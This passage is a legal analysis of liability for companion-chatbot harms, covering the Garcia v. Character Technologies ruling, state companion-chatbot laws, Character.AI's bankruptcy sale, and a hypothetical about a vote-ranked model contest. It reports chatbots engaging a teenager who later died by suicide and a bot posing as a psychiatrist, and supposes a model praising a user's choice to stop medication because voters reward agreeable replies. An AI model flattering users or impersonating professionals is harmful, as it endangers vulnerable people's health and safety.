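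Rialan's statement is unusually frank, but his reasoning would apply differently to a contest. If an outsider had fine-tuned the model, Chai couldn't have claimed all the optimisation as its own, though it would still have chosen the score the outsider was trying to raise.

Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, said it was important to clearly identify who was responsible for such events. He added that using an algorithm could not excuse content publishers from their responsibilities.

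### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most detailed American ruling on these questions comes from a case against Character.AI. According to Dupré, Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of intimate conversations with its characters. She also sued its two founders and Google. Google had supplied Character.AI with computing power and had later paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed its technology and brought the founders back.

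The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), dated 21 May, rejected one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let most of the case go ahead. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The judge therefore decided whether Garcia's claims could succeed if she proved those allegations, not whether Character.AI caused her son's death.

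#### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. The judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the company had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining the relevant similarities.

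She relied partly on a 2024 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently when an algorithm only shows users what it predicts they will like, since no person may have chosen the message. A contest that ranks models by user votes looks similar. If a model wins because users respond to its jealous messages, Chai would have difficulty claiming that those messages express the company's own views. The developer might have a stronger free speech claim if he chose the training dialogues for their content. Neither question came up in the case.

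The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, has criticised the ruling. Its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The judge herself cited cases in which courts refused to treat the ideas in violent video games or Dungeons & Dragons books as defective products.

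#### Defects in the app and ideas in the chat

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that defective products cause. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The design claims included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

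In one of the cases she cited, a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit someone, and the victim blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. A Florida court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not any idea it contained.

By the same logic, a user could argue that a contest's ranking rule is part of the app's design. Chai decides to promote models that get votes, just as Character.AI decided not to check ages. This would let the user challenge the platform's own choice without treating an outside developer's model as the platform's speech. No ruling in *Garcia* extends to ranking rules, since Character.AI ran no such contest. Its outside contributors wrote characters, but according to Garcia, these still depended mainly on the company's own model and training data.

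The judge also found that the defendants could owe users a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. In a contest, the platform most clearly meets this test. A developer can foresee some risks, but has little control over them once the platform is running the model.

#### What the ruling could mean for base models

Google argued that it hadn't made or distributed Character.AI, but the judge let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of it. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the final product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

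Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI and provided computing power the product needed to exist. The judge thought these allegations were enough for the claim to continue. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public wouldn't have been enough.

An organisation that uploads a base model and has no further contact with the people who use it would be in a much stronger position than Google, because it would have taken no part in the integration. The judge also mentioned a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker, and even that didn't count as substantial participation. A user could still argue that the base model was a defective component, since the fine-tuned model contains most of it.

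Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI. That claim requires Google to have actually known of the wrongdoing and substantially helped with it. The judge let the claim go ahead, partly because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. She contrasted Google with Twitter, which the Supreme Court found had not aided terrorists by offering them the same service as everyone else. A base model that anyone can download on the same terms looks more like Twitter's service than Google's.

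#### How the case ended

No jury decided these questions. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family. The 2025 order is so far only a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and other courts may disagree with it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the lawyer Eric Goldman doubts that early rulings like this reveal much about how such cases will end. He suggests that they may be giving plaintiffs false hope, but also that the lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

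### Laws on companion chatbots

California and New York both define companion chatbots by what they do (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). California's Senate Bill 243, signed on 13 October 2025, covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, is narrower. It covers only systems that remember information between sessions to personalise their replies, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

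Both laws exclude customer service bots and systems sold as tools for efficiency or technical help. California's law also excludes standalone voice assistants and bots inside video games.

Chai's app would probably meet California's definition of a companion chatbot, since people use it to talk to characters who act as friends and partners. Whether it meets New York's definition would depend more on how the app handles memory. A hobbyist's model has no access to last week's conversation unless the platform stores it and includes it in the model's input. The same model could therefore be part of a companion chatbot on one app but not on another, without its developer changing anything.

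State officials have so far targeted the company that runs the service. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 over a bot that had posed as a licensed psychiatrist, according to Rijo. Users had created more than 18 million characters on the platform by then, so suing each character's author would have been impractical.

### What liability is worth when the platform is bankrupt

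A company that is responsible for an injury may still be unable to pay for it. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had by then sued the company over teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Lawsuits therefore contributed to the bankruptcy, but the filing doesn't show how much.

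The company has since agreed to sell most of what it owns. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and models, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a licence to some of its intellectual property. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

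The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together with Disney's payment, that comes to $44.7 million, which is less than the company's reported debts even before legal fees.

Suppose the company has $35 million left after costs, and creditors with equal rights claim $50 million in ordinary debts and $50 million for injuries. Each would get 35 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $2 million award would receive $700,000. The real outcome will depend on insurance, which lenders get paid first and what the company has already settled.

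#### A sale without the old liabilities

The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets can often avoid taking on the company's old liabilities. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its offer was $10 million, required a court order finding that the buyer had no liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

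This leaves injured users a larger pool of money to share, because a buyer that had to take on unknown claims would offer less. The winning bid was more than three times the November price. The arrangement still looks unfair, because the new owner gets the app and its users without paying for past harm. The more serious problem is how the app will be run after the sale. According to Rijo, the November contract didn't commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after the sale, although the company says that Smirks and Pangs will maintain its standards.

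Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general asked the court to deal with privacy and the protection of minors before allowing a sale. The sale announced in December excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

#### Weak incentives for a company with little to lose

Bankruptcy also weakens liability before any harm happens. Suppose a platform worth $50 million considers a new ranking rule that would earn it another $10 million but has a 10% chance of causing $300 million in harm. The expected harm is $30 million, so the rule is clearly bad for society. But the platform can't lose more than the $60 million it would then own, so its expected loss is only $6 million, less than the $10 million it would gain.

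Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem. An insurer would have to pay injured users, so it would have a reason to charge more for contests with poor safety checks. The premiums could also make open contests too expensive for small platforms. Another approach is to sue a richer company, as Garcia did with Google. That works only if the company contributed enough to the harm, and the maker of a freely downloadable model often won't have.

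### A hobbyist's model harms a user

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an openly available base model on romance dialogue and wins Chai's contest. Chai adds his model to the blend of models that all its users get. An adult in California tells her AI companion that she wants to stop taking her medication. The companion praises her courage, she stops, and she ends up in hospital. She sues Chai, the hobbyist and the base model's maker.

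| Defendant | Her best argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | It ranked and served the model, and could foresee and control the risk | Showing that the app's design caused the injury, and not just an idea in the chat |
| The hobbyist | His training data taught the model to support whatever users want | Proving that his model caused the reply, and collecting money from him |
| The base model's maker | It supplied a defective component | Fine-tuning changed the model, and the maker took no part in the contest |

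Her case against Chai is the strongest. If a California court followed the reasoning in *Garcia*, it could treat the ranking rule and the missing safeguards as product defects. Chai's limit on liability wouldn't apply, because the harm was to her health. But the *Garcia* order applied Florida law and concerned a child, so a California court might see an adult's decision about her own medication differently.

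Her lawyers would want to know which model wrote each reply, which candidate replies Chai's filter rejected and what Chai's tests had found. If Chai had noticed that voters liked the model partly because it supported reckless plans, and promoted it anyway, Chai would be in serious trouble. If the company had tested the model thoroughly with questions about medication and found nothing wrong, it would have a much better defence.

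Chai would also have a better defence if she had used the model in the experimental mode. The company could argue that she had chosen to try untested models and agreed to share her chats. That argument is somewhat persuasive for an adult who knew what the mode was for, but not very persuasive if Chai told her only that she could help to rate new characters.

If Chai lost and paid her $500,000, it could demand the whole amount from the hobbyist under the contest agreement. He could argue that Chai's metric and filter had caused much of the harm, and a court might refuse to make him pay for Chai's mistakes. But he would need a lawyer to make that argument, and the legal fees could easily exceed his prize.

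If she lived in France, the *Garcia* order and California's companion law would be of little direct help to her. The European Union has its own rules on AI and defective products, which could divide responsibility differently. Chai's user agreement is governed by California law, but a French court might not let that clause override the protections European consumers normally have. She would still face the same practical problem, because the evidence about what caused the reply would be on Chai's computers in another country.

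The hobbyist's contract with Chai would be the same wherever she lived. Its indemnity covers outsiders' claims from any country, so a student in Brazil could owe money to a company in California because of an injury in France. Disputes over the agreement go to courts in Santa Clara County. Even if Chai won there, it would probably have to enforce the judgment in Brazil against someone with few assets. In practice, the cost would probably stay with Chai or, if Chai couldn't pay, with the injured woman.
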